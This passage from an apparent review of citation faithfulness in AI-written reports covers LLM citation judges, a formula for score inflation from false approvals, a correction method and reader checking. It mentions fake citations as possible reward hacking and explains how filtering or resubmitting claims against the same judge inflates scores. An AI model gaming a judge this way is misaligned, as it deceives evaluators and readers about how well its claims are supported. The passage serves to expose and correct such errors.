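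*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that checking whether a legal authority supports a statement remains hard even when the judge already has the right authority. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check for invented references agreed with people on only 46 percent of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases.

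Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily make citation checks more reliable. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight models on 624 claims with citations and finds no statistically clear difference in how well they judge support. But the "correct" labels came from six other language models, so the test can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among judges can't reveal shared mistakes either, unless someone compares it with reliable labels.

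### How false approvals inflate a score

A judge can wrongly reject a supported claim or wrongly approve an unsupported one. If s is the true share of supported claims, a the share of supported claims that the judge approves, and b the share of unsupported claims that it approves, then

measured score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a judge approves 95 percent of supported claims and 30 percent of unsupported ones:

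| Claims truly supported (%) | Measured score (%) | Approved claims that are unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49.5 | 42 |
| 60 | 69.0 | 17 |
| 90 | 88.5 | 3 |

In the middle row, the judge labels 85 percent of all claims correctly, which is roughly the agreement with people that Gao and colleagues reported for citation recall in ALCE. Its errors still raise the score by 9 points. They add almost 20 points to the worst system's score and slightly lower the best system's, so the systems look more alike than they are.

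The inflation is greater when a system uses the same judge to filter its answers. If a program deletes every claim the judge rejects in the middle row, the judge will score the rest at 100 percent, although only 83 percent are supported. Rewriting rejected claims and resubmitting them can make this worse. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an unsupported claim has a 30 percent chance of passing on the first attempt but a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

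A developer can correct the average by having people label a sample of supported and unsupported claims, estimating a and b from it, and solving the formula for s:

s = (measured score − b) / (a − b)

For a score of 69 percent, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60, the true share. The correction doesn't show which claims the judge got wrong, and it fails if the judge makes different mistakes on new material.

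### Whether readers check

An imperfect citation can still be useful because it gives the reader a place to look. In the SEMQA study, marked quotations made checking faster.

But the people in that study were assigned to rate the answers. None of these studies measured how often ordinary readers open a source. Singha Roy and colleagues write that people increasingly use AI reports as a substitute for reading the literature, which would leave most citations unchecked. Even people assigned to check sources don't always do so carefully. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* attributes some of its human judges' mistakes to not reading the passages closely.

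Occasional checks can still be worthwhile. Suppose three of a report's 20 citations don't support their claims. A reader who checks two citations at random has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. Checking five raises the chance to 60 percent, and finding one bad citation may be enough to make the reader distrust the rest.

A reader who opens the manual can see whether a quotation was invented or attached to the wrong claim, but not whether the manual itself is wrong. The check can also be falsely reassuring when the model answered from memory, because the reader still finds the expected words in the cited passage. The technician would have to read two pages past the quotation to find the lower limit for hot-water systems.

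Software could make that last check easier by showing exceptions and contrary passages next to the supporting one. Singha Roy and colleagues tried something similar with Luna and Sonnet 5, giving the models evidence collected for and against their claims and asking them to revise their reports. Scores on a checklist written by experts rose by 4 and 12 points, respectively, compared with about one point or less when the models revised without new evidence. Readers might benefit from the same evidence, particularly doctors and technicians who have no time to read the whole source.
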